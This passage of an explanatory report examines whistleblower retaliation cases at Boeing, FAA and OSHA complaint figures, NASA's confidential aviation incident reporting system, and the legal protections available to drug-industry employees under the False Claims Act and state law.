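| May 2022 | The judge refuses to dismiss part of the case, as Boeing had asked |
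| November 2022 | The judge dismisses a counterclaim by Boeing for breach of contract |
| July 2023 | The judge issues a notice of hearing |
| September and December 2023 | The judge orders Boeing to hand over more evidence |
| 9 March 2024 | Barnett dies |
| September 2025 | Boeing and his family settle |

OSHA took almost four years to complete an investigation that should have taken 60 days. The November 2020 date comes from WeMoral's *John Barnett*, which is not a strong source, but the date fits the docket because Barnett had only 30 days to object to OSHA's findings. The same page gives June 2024 as the planned trial date.

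OSHA's reason for rejecting the complaint is known only second-hand. According to an internal email from March 2024, quoted in Al Jazeera's *Boeing hit with 32 whistleblower claims, as dead worker’s case reviewed*, a Labor Department official understood that OSHA had found no evidence of a violation of "the underlying laws". If that phrase means aviation safety law, the reasoning was wrong, because Barnett needed only a reasonable belief in a violation, and the FAA had confirmed one in March 2017. But the phrase might mean AIR21 itself. OSHA began to review the decision after Barnett's death, but Al Jazeera could not establish the outcome.

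Barnett's case was also difficult because Boeing had never dismissed him. Many of the acts he complained of, such as the 2014 review, were more than two years old when he filed, far outside the 90-day deadline. His lawyers therefore argued that managers had created a hostile work environment, which courts can treat as one continuing wrong, and had eventually forced him out. Retaliation through years of gradual mistreatment is much harder to prove than a firing the day after a report.

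In March 2024 Barnett spent two days answering lawyers' questions under oath. He took his own life, aged 62, on the morning he was due to continue. Malone reports in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, a *Seattle Times* investigation, that Barnett's lawyer and a close friend both cited the stress of the case as a factor.

His family continued the AIR21 case and in March 2025 also sued Boeing for wrongful death, accusing it of a "campaign of harassment, abuse and intimidation", according to ABC News' *The family of an airplane safety whistleblower is suing Boeing*. Boeing settled the lawsuit that September for at least $50,000, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, and denied that it had contributed to his death (Claims Journal, 2025). Catchpole's *Boeing settles lawsuit on wrongful death claim related to deceased whistleblower* reported that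 separate, undisclosed terms ended the retaliation claim. The $50,000 may therefore be only a small part of what Boeing paid. With that claim settled, no judge will rule on whether Boeing retaliated.

### Sam Mohawk and the missing 737 parts

Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at the Renton factory, made claims about the 737 MAX that resembled Barnett's about the 787. In a complaint to OSHA on 11 June 2024, he said the factory was losing hundreds of defective parts and he feared workers were installing them. About 60 parts, including 42 rudders, were outdoors when the FAA announced an inspection in June 2023, and Mohawk said Boeing moved about 80 per cent of them to hide them from the agency.

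Two months later, Mohawk said, a senior manager ordered staff to cancel records of defective parts. He reported this through Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system. Months later, the report went to the managers he had complained about.

Boeing investigated his claims twice. It reviewed documents, observed work at the factory and interviewed employees. It told Malone that it had found no evidence of defective parts on aircraft and that none of his concerns affected safety.

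The FAA had already found weaknesses in the same part of the factory. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency sent about 35 staff to audit Renton and a supplier's factory for six weeks. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that the auditors found no process at Renton for controlling scrap parts after they left secure storage and before they were destroyed. They also found an unlocked parts store and a procedure that let quality staff delete records.

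These findings support Mohawk's claim that Boeing had poor control of defective parts, but they do not show that anyone installed the missing parts. Boeing's review of its documents is not conclusive either, if employees could delete the records. Boeing had installed defective parts before. In 2021 it agreed to pay the FAA at least $17 million, partly for installing defective wing components on 178 MAX aircraft.

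The auditors also met employees who had reported smaller problems without result. One mechanic measured a gap around a door with a one-inch piece of ruler he kept in his wallet. He had done so for at least three years and was teaching a trainee to do the same. He said he and others had told the company they lacked the right tool.

### Sam Salehpour and Joshua Dean

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, said that workers were leaving gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage and that these gaps could make the joints wear out early. He also said he had faced threats for raising this. Boeing denied that the aircraft had a structural problem. At a briefing in April 2024, Boeing engineers said they had put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, almost four times the number in the aircraft's design life, without finding fatigue in its composite structure.

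That is substantial evidence that the design is durable, but weaker evidence about the aircraft Salehpour described, because a test airframe may not have the same gaps. The FAA investigated his claims, but the subcommittee's September 2024 memo does not include a result.

Joshua Dean was a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, the Kansas company that built the MAX's fuselage. He reported that workers had drilled holes incorrectly in the aft pressure bulkhead, which helps hold in the cabin's air. Dean said managers did nothing. Spirit dismissed him in April 2023, saying he had missed other defects during an inspection. That August, Boeing disclosed that some MAX fuselages had misdrilled holes in the bulkhead. Dean had been right about the defect, but this does not settle why Spirit dismissed him. He died of a sudden infection on 30 April 2024, aged 45.

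His former colleague Santiago Paredes avoided the FAA's whistleblower system because he did not trust it. Instead, he became a witness, at first anonymously, in a shareholders' lawsuit against Spirit. Paredes told Malone that someone at Spirit later called his new employer to warn that it had "a mole". Spirit declined to comment on his retaliation claim.

Internal reports did sometimes lead to action. In April 2024 a 787 worker in South Carolina told Boeing that colleagues might have skipped required inspections, and the company informed the FAA. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Boeing began to reinspect every 787 still in production, while the FAA investigated whether employees had falsified records. Boeing said there was no immediate danger to aircraft in flight.

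### The expert panel and the Senate hearings

After the two MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had several reporting systems and that confusion about them "may discourage employees from submitting safety concerns". Malone also reports that employees doubted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and that managers sometimes investigated complaints against themselves, which is the same fault that Barnett and Mohawk described.

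The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management, which made it harder for supervisors to interfere with them. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

The Senate's investigations subcommittee opened its inquiry in March 2024. Democratic staff wrote its memos, but the senior Republican, Ron Johnson, had signed the letters requesting documents from Boeing and the FAA. Salehpour and Ed Pierson, the former Renton manager, testified on 17 April. The next day the engineers' union filed its own complaint that Boeing had retaliated against its members, according to Fortune (2024).

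Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, testified on 18 June. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him how many people the company had fired for retaliating against whistleblowers. Calhoun said that he did not have the number but knew that it happened. Whether he meant the retaliation or the firings, he conceded that some managers had retaliated, but not that Boeing had retaliated against any of the people named here. Calhoun also promised to meet Mohawk, but he stepped down in August and the meeting never took place.

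### What the complaint figures cover

OSHA received 32 retaliation complaints against Boeing between December 2020 and March 2024, according to records that Al Jazeera obtained. Only 13 came under the aviation statute, while 15 came under a workplace safety law. Of the complaints with a stated outcome, two ended in a payment and OSHA closed the rest without taking action. Five were still open.

These figures are weak evidence of how often Boeing retaliates. The records do not describe the allegations, and they leave out employees who complained to another agency or did not complain at all. OSHA can also close a complaint without finding it false. The most common reason for closing one was that the employee had missed the deadline, which happened in seven cases, at least a quarter of those closed.

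The other figures concern safety reports to the FAA, which received 728 from 2020 through 2023. About 62 of them, or 8.5 per cent, led it to find a violation. Malone's original article shows that these figures cover the whole of aviation, including reports by the FAA's own employees. Boeing's share was probably small, since the FAA counted only 11 whistleblower reports about the company in 2023. Some summaries, including Walsh's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, wrongly present the figures as complaints about Boeing.

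The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten of the 728 reports before investigating the facts, and found a violation in about one in seven of the rest. Some of the dismissed reports repeated an allegation the agency was already investigating, so the low overall rate of violations found does not mean that more than 90 per cent of the reports were wrong or ignored.

The FAA objected that the article understated how many complaints it investigates and how independent the responsible office is. Its spokesman told Malone that the law bars the agency's administrator from blocking an investigation. In June 2024, the FAA had said that it thoroughly investigates "every report" (Fortune, 2024), which is hard to reconcile with the number it dismissed at the first stage.

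### Since the blow-out

After the panel blew out, reports to the FAA about Boeing rose from fewer than one a month in 2023 to about 25 a month. The FAA received 126 between 5 January and the end of May 2024, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). Both the company and the FAA had urged employees to come forward, and the news coverage may have persuaded some that somebody would listen. These explanations are much more plausible than a 25-fold increase in danger at Boeing's factories, so the 2023 figure was a poor guide to how many employees had concerns.

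Many of Boeing's manufacturing staff still felt under pressure. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 of them in May 2024, and only 47 per cent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The FAA was then limiting MAX production to 38 a month, below the 52 that Boeing had reached in 2018.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for violations around the time of the blow-out. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee who did certification work for the agency had judged a MAX non-compliant, and that a colleague had pressed the employee to approve it so that the company could deliver it on time.

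Claims of retaliation have continued. Romero (2026) reports in *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR* that a senior pilot sued Boeing in September 2026, alleging that human resources had forwarded his confidential complaint to the manager it concerned and that the company fired him weeks later. His complaint may not have been about safety, but an engineer with a safety concern would have good reason to wonder whether her report would stay confidential.

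## What does confidential incident reporting add in aviation?

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and has kept its promises of confidentiality much better than Boeing kept its own. The system takes reports about flight safety from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Most reporters describe events they took part in, often including their own mistakes, so the system serves a different purpose from the whistleblower laws.

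### The crash of TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to Dulles because of high winds. A controller cleared it to approach the runway when it was still 44 nautical miles out, and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. He noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided it did not apply to his route. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

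Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline (United, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*) had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. Afterwards they realised how low they had been and told their company, which had recently begun to let pilots report incidents anonymously and without punishment. After contacting FAA staff at the Dulles tower, the airline believed that controllers would handle the approach differently. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. It therefore made no recommendation to the FAA and only sent a reminder to its own crews. These details come from *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents.

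No system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) treats this as the lesson. Witnesses also told the investigators that people kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. But the NTSB found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots could misunderstand "cleared for the approach". The US Air Force and TWA itself had both pointed this out. A better channel might have carried the warning to TWA's pilots, but the FAA already knew enough to remove the ambiguity.

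### Why the FAA gave the job to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) let anyone write to the agency about a hazard. If someone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The agency promised to keep names secret on written request, as far as the law allowed.

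These terms were generous, but a pilot still had to confess to the agency that could suspend his licence. Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's scheme, recalled in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that misgivings about the FAA's role soon became obvious. The FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports, and agreed to pay for the work. NASA began on 15 April 1976.

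*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) states that NASA received 1,464 reports in the programme's first three months, and that about 99 per cent of the reporters gave their names. This suggests that people trusted NASA, although they also had a practical reason to give their names, since NASA sent back a slip proving that they had filed.

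### What happens to one report

Suppose a first officer misreads a confusing chart and descends a thousand feet below her assigned altitude, but nobody is hurt. She reports it on NASA's online form, and two analysts with experience in flying, air traffic control or maintenance screen her report within five working days.

Her report stays confidential because it describes neither an accident nor a crime. NASA would have sent an accident report to the NTSB and the FAA, and a crime report to the Justice Department and the FAA, with her name on either. An analyst may call her to ask why she read the chart as she did. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies her, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. The analysts delete any other names, including her airline's, and NASA later destroys the original. From then on, nobody at NASA can identify her, even to ask another question.

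The analysts combine reports about the same event, classify the causes, and put selected cases in a public database. If they see a hazard that needs attention, they alert an organisation that can deal with it. In 2023, after an alert about its taxiways, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" on a stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use.

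NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In the reporting system's first three months, NASA sent out 130 alerts, and Billings and colleagues counted 108 replies. In 70 cases somebody had acted, was acting or planned to act, though in 19 of those the work had begun before the alert arrived. Response rates were later much lower, at between 24 and 36 per cent a year from 1999 to 2006, according to an older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Some organisations may have fixed the problem without replying, but NASA has no power to find out.

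### What the immunity covers

The first officer has two kinds of protection. One is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which forbids the FAA from using her report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA adopted this rule in 1979 but had promised much the same since 1976.

The regulation does not help her if the FAA learns of the descent from radar records. In that case, she needs the waiver of penalties. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

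- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence or qualifications for her job.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent her report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

A pilot who broke a rule on purpose therefore cannot get the waiver. The FAA can punish him based on other evidence, but it still may not use his report against him unless the report describes a crime or an accident.

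The waiver was broader until July 1979, when the FAA narrowed it after a dispute about whether reporters needed it. Reynard thought keeping the original version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thought such a system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports as evidence. This seems right, because few people will report themselves if the authorities can use the report against them.

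### The airlines' own programmes

Many airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, under agreements with the FAA and usually a union. An employee reports to her company's programme, and a committee with one member each from the company, the union and the FAA reviews the report and tries to agree on whether to accept it and what to do about it. If they accept it, the employee normally avoids an FAA penalty and company discipline, though she may have to retrain. The programmes exclude crimes, deliberate disregard for safety, drug and alcohol offences, and falsification.

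By September 2010, 59 carriers had 149 such programmes, according to NASA. Of these, 58 were for pilots, 37 for mechanics and 17 for flight attendants. Most programmes sent copies of their reports to NASA electronically, so an employee could use both systems without writing a second report.

Unlike NASA, the committee knows which airline is involved, can interview the people concerned, and can get a procedure changed at that company. But the employee has to trust both her employer and her regulator. She also learns whether the committee will accept her case only after she has described it, whereas NASA's conditions are the same for everyone and known in advance.

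An action programme, like a nuclear plant's employee concerns programme, depends on the company's willingness to take part. But the company does not control it alone, because someone from the FAA and someone from the union also see each case. Boeing's Speak Up channel, by contrast, could pass a complaint to the managers it was about.

### What the numbers can show

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it now usually gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, and mechanics sent only 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

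These figures are not a measure of danger, because the number of reports also depends on how much flying there is and what ways people have to report. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground. The share from air traffic controllers has varied even more. It fell from about a third in a 1976 sample to about 1 per cent by the late 2000s. It then rose to about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011, after NASA began to receive copies of reports from a new action programme for controllers, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

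Between 2001 and 2004, NASA tried to measure how often things go wrong by surveying more than 29,000 pilots about the hours they had flown and the incidents they had seen. Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that the National Research Council advised against using the results to estimate rates or trends. The council found that the questionnaires combined very different kinds of flying and asked pilots for facts they were unlikely to know.

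The action programmes have the same weakness. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs one for many smaller operators, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called a decline in reports encouraging, but the foundation planned to check that "reporting fatigue" was not the cause. Earlier that year, it had acknowledged that employees might be taking part less, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025).

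Voluntary reports are much better at revealing that a hazard exists and why somebody made a mistake. A single believable account of a misleading chart is reason enough to check the chart. NASA says its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential activity during critical stages of a flight. But *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a scholarly chapter, points out that many voluntary reports only remind operators of hazards they understand well yet find hard to avoid.

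### Honest error and concealment

Confidential reporting works well for honest mistakes because the person who knows most about a mistake gains from reporting it. She may escape a penalty, nobody else has to take the blame, and the remedy is often a clearer chart or a better-placed sign. By the mid-1990s NASA had received over 297,000 reports, and Reynard wrote that more than 70 per cent described human errors, which most reporters admitted frankly.

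A whistleblower usually accuses someone else, often someone with power over her. A mechanic whose manager is hiding defects, for example, has broken no rule, so the waiver doesn't help her. NASA's analysts can question her, but they may not contact anyone else to check her story. They also delete the company's name. If forty colleagues sent the same complaint, a reader of the public database could not tell that they all worked for one firm. An alert could reach the FAA, but it would give an inspector little to start an investigation from.

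Her position is worse if the manager told her to sign for an inspection that nobody had done, and she did. Her violation was deliberate, so she cannot get the waiver. Falsifying a maintenance record can also be a crime, in which case NASA would send her confession to the Justice Department with her name on it. Excluding crimes and deliberate violations is reasonable, since otherwise a pilot who flew drunk could escape punishment by filing a report. But managers often need junior employees' help to conceal a problem, and the exclusion discourages those employees from coming forward.

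NASA cannot protect her from her employer either. If only three people knew about the missing inspection, the company may guess who reported it. Her report to NASA is probably protected activity under AIR21, but she would have to show that the company knew or suspected she had made it, and NASA would no longer have a record of her name.

People can also report only what they are in a position to see. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, American pilots told NASA that the aircraft had unexpectedly pitched nose-down, and one complained that the flight manual was inadequate. These incidents probably did not involve MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in both crashes, because they happened with the autopilot on, when MCAS does not operate. The pilots could not have known of the doubts Boeing's staff had raised about MCAS, which were in internal documents that NASA had no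 power to demand.

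## Which laws protect a drug company employee who reports a danger?

Congress has never passed an equivalent of Section 211 or AIR21 for the drug industry. A chemist who tells the FDA that her employer is shipping contaminated antibiotics must either show that her report falls under a law about something else, such as fraud against the government or shareholders, or rely on her state's law.

The U.S. Code's *Employee protections*, 21 U.S.C. 399d, binds only companies that make, pack, transport, import or otherwise handle food. Some guides to whistleblower law present it as protection for drug workers, an easy mistake because the section belongs to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added it in January 2011 as part of a food safety law. It gives workers 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, applies the contributing-factor test, protects workers who refuse unlawful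 tasks, and allows them a jury trial in federal court if the department has not decided within 210 days. A worker who reports mould in an injectable steroid has none of these rights under this section.

The section applies only to employers that handle food, but the report may concern any provision of the same chapter of the Code, which also contains the drug rules. An employee of a company that makes both infant formula and medicines could therefore argue that the section protects her report about a medicine. Most drug company employees could not make that argument. A 2008 statute protects people who report dangerous consumer products, but its definition of consumer products excludes drugs.

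### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

In 1975, Dr Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team at Ortho Pharmaceutical, a New Jersey company, that was developing a liquid form of the diarrhoea drug loperamide for infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer, at 44 times the concentration the FDA would have permitted in a diet drink. The team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable. Under pressure from management, her colleagues later agreed to continue, but Pierce refused because she believed her Hippocratic oath forbade her to give the drug to patients while its safety was in doubt. Her supervisor took her off the project. She regarded this as a demotion, resigned and sued.

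An appeals court ordered a full trial, but in 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation* and ended her case. But the court also held, for the first time, that an employee in New Jersey could sue over a dismissal that went against "a clear mandate of public policy". It said such a mandate might come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics.

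Pierce lost because the court found no such mandate in her case. She did not claim that the research was illegal, and the court thought the Hippocratic oath too general to forbid it. The court treated the dispute as a difference of medical opinion and feared that research would become chaotic if one doctor's conscience could stop a project. It also saw no imminent danger to patients, because Ortho could not test the drug on people without going through the FDA first.

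For its last reason, the court treated the existence of a licensing authority as an argument against protecting the employee, which is only partly convincing. The FDA could have stopped the trial, but it would have judged the drug largely on information from Ortho, whose only physician on the project had just left. An internal objection is also most useful before anyone has taken the drug, but the court thought the danger was too remote at that stage.

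New Jersey's legislature went further in 1986 with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. The Act protects an employee who reports, to a supervisor or a public body, conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. It also protects one who objects to or refuses to take part in conduct she reasonably believes is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment. She no longer has to prove that the employer broke a law or violated public policy. She can ask for a jury trial, reinstatement, lost pay and punitive damages.

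Pierce would have had a stronger case under the Act, but she could still have lost, because she would have had to identify a public policy that the saccharin formula might have violated. The Act has helped at least one scientist in a similar position. In 1998 the state's highest court upheld a verdict for a Mobil toxicologist who lost his job after warning the company's Japanese subsidiary that its petrol contained too much benzene.

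The Act normally requires an employee to tell a supervisor in writing and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem before she goes to a public body. This is a drawback if she distrusts her managers. A nuclear worker, by contrast, may go straight to the NRC. The Act also applies only in New Jersey. Many drug companies have offices or factories there, but an employee who does the same job in Georgia may have no claim at all.

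### How a False Claims Act case works

The False Claims Act protects an employee in any state, and can also bring her a reward, if her report concerns fraud on the government. She starts by filing a complaint under seal, meaning the court keeps it secret, and she serves it only on the government. The seal lasts 60 days, and a judge can extend it for good cause (Willett, 2026, *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). It often lasts for years. Meanwhile, the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join the case.

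If the government joins the case, it takes the lead. Otherwise, the relator may continue alone at her own expense. The government can still join later, and it can have the case dismissed over her objection.

A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If fraud involving a drug cost Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for the elderly and the poor, $10 million, the company would owe $30 million before penalties. The relator normally gets 15 to 25 per cent of that ($4.5 million to $7.5 million) if the government joined the case. If she won without the government, she gets 25 to 30 per cent ($7.5 million to $9 million). Drug companies have paid far larger sums in some of these cases, which helps to explain why a person might risk a career to bring one. But most of the money comes years after she has lost her salary, and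 she gets no share if the government recovers nothing.

The Act also lets an employee who suffers retaliation sue her employer to recover her job, double her lost pay and her legal fees. She has three years to sue and goes directly to federal court, which avoids the delays at OSHA but leaves her without an agency to investigate for her. Until 2009 this protection covered only people taking steps towards a fraud suit. Congress then extended it to other efforts to stop fraud, such as telling a supervisor or refusing to take part, according to The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026). The firm, which represents employees, won more than $819,000 for a client in one of the first trials under the new wording. The jury did not have to find that he had planned a lawsuit or even heard of the Act.

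A drug company employee has more to prove about her employer's reasons than an aviation or nuclear worker does. In *DiFiore v. CSL Behring* (2018), a case against a maker of blood-plasma medicines, the Third Circuit held that the employee must show she would have kept her job if she had not reported. An employee who would probably have been laid off anyway loses under that test, while a nuclear technician with the same evidence can still win under Section 211.

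### Turning a dangerous drug into a false claim

Suppose a chemist finds that colleagues at an antibiotics factory have been inventing the results of sterility tests. Drug law treats any medicine made without following good manufacturing practice as "adulterated", even if nobody can show that a particular vial is contaminated, and the FDA can act on this fact alone. To sue under the False Claims Act, however, the chemist has to show that the company knowingly caused someone to send a false claim for payment to a government program such as Medicare, and that the falsehood mattered to the program's decision to pay.

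Courts do not always accept that billing the government for a bad drug is a false claim. A former employee sued Omnicare, a pharmacy company, over drugs it had repackaged in a building contaminated with penicillin, which can kill people who are allergic to it. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit ruled against him, even assuming the drugs were adulterated. The court reasoned that Medicare and Medicaid paid for drugs that the FDA had approved and did not make payment depend on compliance with manufacturing rules.

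The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation did not matter to payment. An employee who convinces the FDA that a problem exists may therefore weaken her own fraud case if the agency leaves the drug on the market and Medicare keeps paying for it.

Treating a danger as a false claim also changes which dangers are worth reporting. Medicare does not usually pay for a drug that is still in development, so an employee who spots a hazard early, as Pierce did, may have no false claim to report. A lethal fault in a drug for a few hundred privately insured patients may support no case, even though a minor fault in a drug that earns billions from Medicare can support a large one. While the lawsuit is under seal, the employee who filed it generally cannot tell patients about it. The Department of Justice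 can alert the FDA during that time, but its task is to recover money.

### When the employee forgets to mention fraud

An employee who describes the problem only as a breach of drug rules can lose the Act's protection. Alex Booker, who sold the antipsychotic Geodon for Pfizer, said the company had fired him for objecting to its promotion of the drug for uses the FDA had not approved. In *Booker v. Pfizer* (2017), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the rejection of his retaliation claim because he had complained that the promotion broke regulations but had no evidence that he had complained about false claims on the government. The court also rejected a fraud suit by Booker and a colleague, because they offered overall figures for Medicaid spending on Geodon but could not identify an actual false claim.

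Booker could have made a protected objection to the same conduct. Medicaid does not cover every unapproved use, so illegal promotion can lead doctors to write prescriptions that the programme should not pay for. If he had told his manager that Medicaid was paying for such prescriptions, he would have had a much stronger case. A sales representative without a lawyer is unlikely to know this when he first complains.

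Brook Jackson's case shows the same limit in a clinical trial. In September 2020 Ventavia Research Group hired her to help run three sites in the trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Over about two weeks, she repeatedly told her supervisors that staff were breaking the trial's protocol and regulations, and recommended that the company stop enrolling volunteers until it had dealt with the problems. She then contacted the FDA. Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit", and resumed enrolment the next day.

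Jackson sued Ventavia for retaliation, and sued Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor for fraud. In *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2023), Judge Truncale dismissed all her claims but left her free to plead retaliation again. She filed again, arguing that the FDA would not have authorised the vaccine, nor the government bought it, if the companies had submitted honest data. The government then intervened to end the fraud case because, as Willett records, it said her claims lacked merit, rested on misinformation and conflicted with public health policy. No court tested her evidence at a trial, so we cannot judge from the outcome how well Ventavia had run its sites.

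On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of both parts of her case. According to Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026), an account by a law firm that advises employers, the judges found the timing of her firing "suspicious". But she had not alleged that her reports concerned fraud on the government, that Ventavia knew she was trying to expose such fraud, or even that it knew she had contacted the FDA. Sheppard adds that telling a federal agency about a regulatory problem does not by itself connect the problem to fraud.

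The law protects a nuclear worker who takes a safety concern to the NRC, even if she doesn't mention money. Jackson took hers to the FDA, which would decide whether to authorise the vaccine, but this did not protect her under the False Claims Act. The federal trial court dismissed her other claims and then declined to hear her claim under state law.

### Listed companies and federal contractors

An employee whose company's shares trade on a stock exchange may be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act instead, as Trevor Murray did against UBS. The Act protects reports of shareholder fraud and several other kinds of fraud, and the employee has 180 days to complain to OSHA. For example, it probably protects a statistician who discovers that her company left heart attacks out of the trial results it gave investors and tells her manager, because the omission could mislead shareholders about a drug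 on which the share price depends. If the company had disclosed the heart attacks and sold the drug anyway, her report that the drug was too dangerous might not be protected. Many small drug developers are not listed, so their staff usually cannot use the Act.

A law that Congress created in 2013 and later made permanent protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients. The Employment Law Group recommends combining it with the False Claims Act. Unlike the fraud laws, it expressly covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it comes closest to the protection drug workers lack. But selling a medicine to patients whose bills Medicare pays is probably not enough to bring a company under the law. The employee must also report to someone on the statute's list, which includes inspectors general, members of Congress and managers responsible for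 dealing with misconduct, but does not clearly include ordinary FDA inspectors.

### The constitutional challenge to private suits

The False Claims Act's reward depends on private suits, and some judges doubt that the Constitution allows them. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer in 2019 for allegedly giving Medicare false diagnosis codes. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case and became the first federal judge to declare the private-suit provisions unconstitutional, according to the National Law Review's *The Battle Continues*. She reasoned that a private person who sues to enforce the law for the United States exercises executive power as an officer, and that the President must appoint such officers, but nobody had appointed Zafirov.

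The companies she sued also argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, and that he cannot fulfill his constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out if he lacks enough control over relators. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, sees a "manifest conflict" between the modern Act and the Constitution's text, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*.

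The government had declined to join Zafirov's fraud case, but entered it to defend the statute. Both argued that relators are private people who pursue a private interest and hold no continuing office. Supporters also point out that Congress passed the Act in 1863 and that courts rejected the same objections decades ago (Constitutional Accountability Center, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*). Another response to the complaint that the President lacks control is that the government can dismiss a relator's case, a power it used against Jackson. But the more firmly the government controls these suits, the less an employee can rely on them when officials do not want to pursue the matter.

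On 1 September 2026, a unanimous Eleventh Circuit panel reversed Mizelle's ruling in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). It held that relators are not officers, because each serves in a single case, receives at most a one-off payment and has no successor. Four other appeals courts had already reached the same result. But the panel sent the two remaining arguments back to the trial court, so Zafirov's case could still fail on either of them.

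Other cases may settle the question sooner. A challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit, where some judges have criticised private suits. In the Third Circuit, the drug maker Janssen is contesting a $1.64 billion award over its promotion of HIV drugs. The judges heard argument in March 2026, but the case has since gone to mediation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). A settlement would leave the issue undecided in that circuit. Eli Lilly failed to have the provisions struck down, but three Supreme Court justices have said that the arguments against private suits are substantial or deserve the Court's attention.

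If the challengers eventually win, the protection clause could well survive, because the Attorney General could still sue for fraud and employees could still report it to him. A drug company employee would then keep her right to sue over a lost job, but she could no longer start a fraud case herself or claim a relator's share of the money.

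## What did whistleblowers inside drug companies bring to light?

David Franklin, Cheryl Eckard and Dinesh Thakur received about $169 million between them as relators under the False Claims Act. Each had reported conduct that put patients at risk and cost the government money. Brook Jackson, who reported problems in the trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, received nothing because the courts dismissed her case.

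### David Franklin and Neurontin

In December 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin only for use alongside other epilepsy medicines. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved, or "off-label", uses, but its maker may not promote those uses. Neurontin's maker, Warner-Lambert, promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004).

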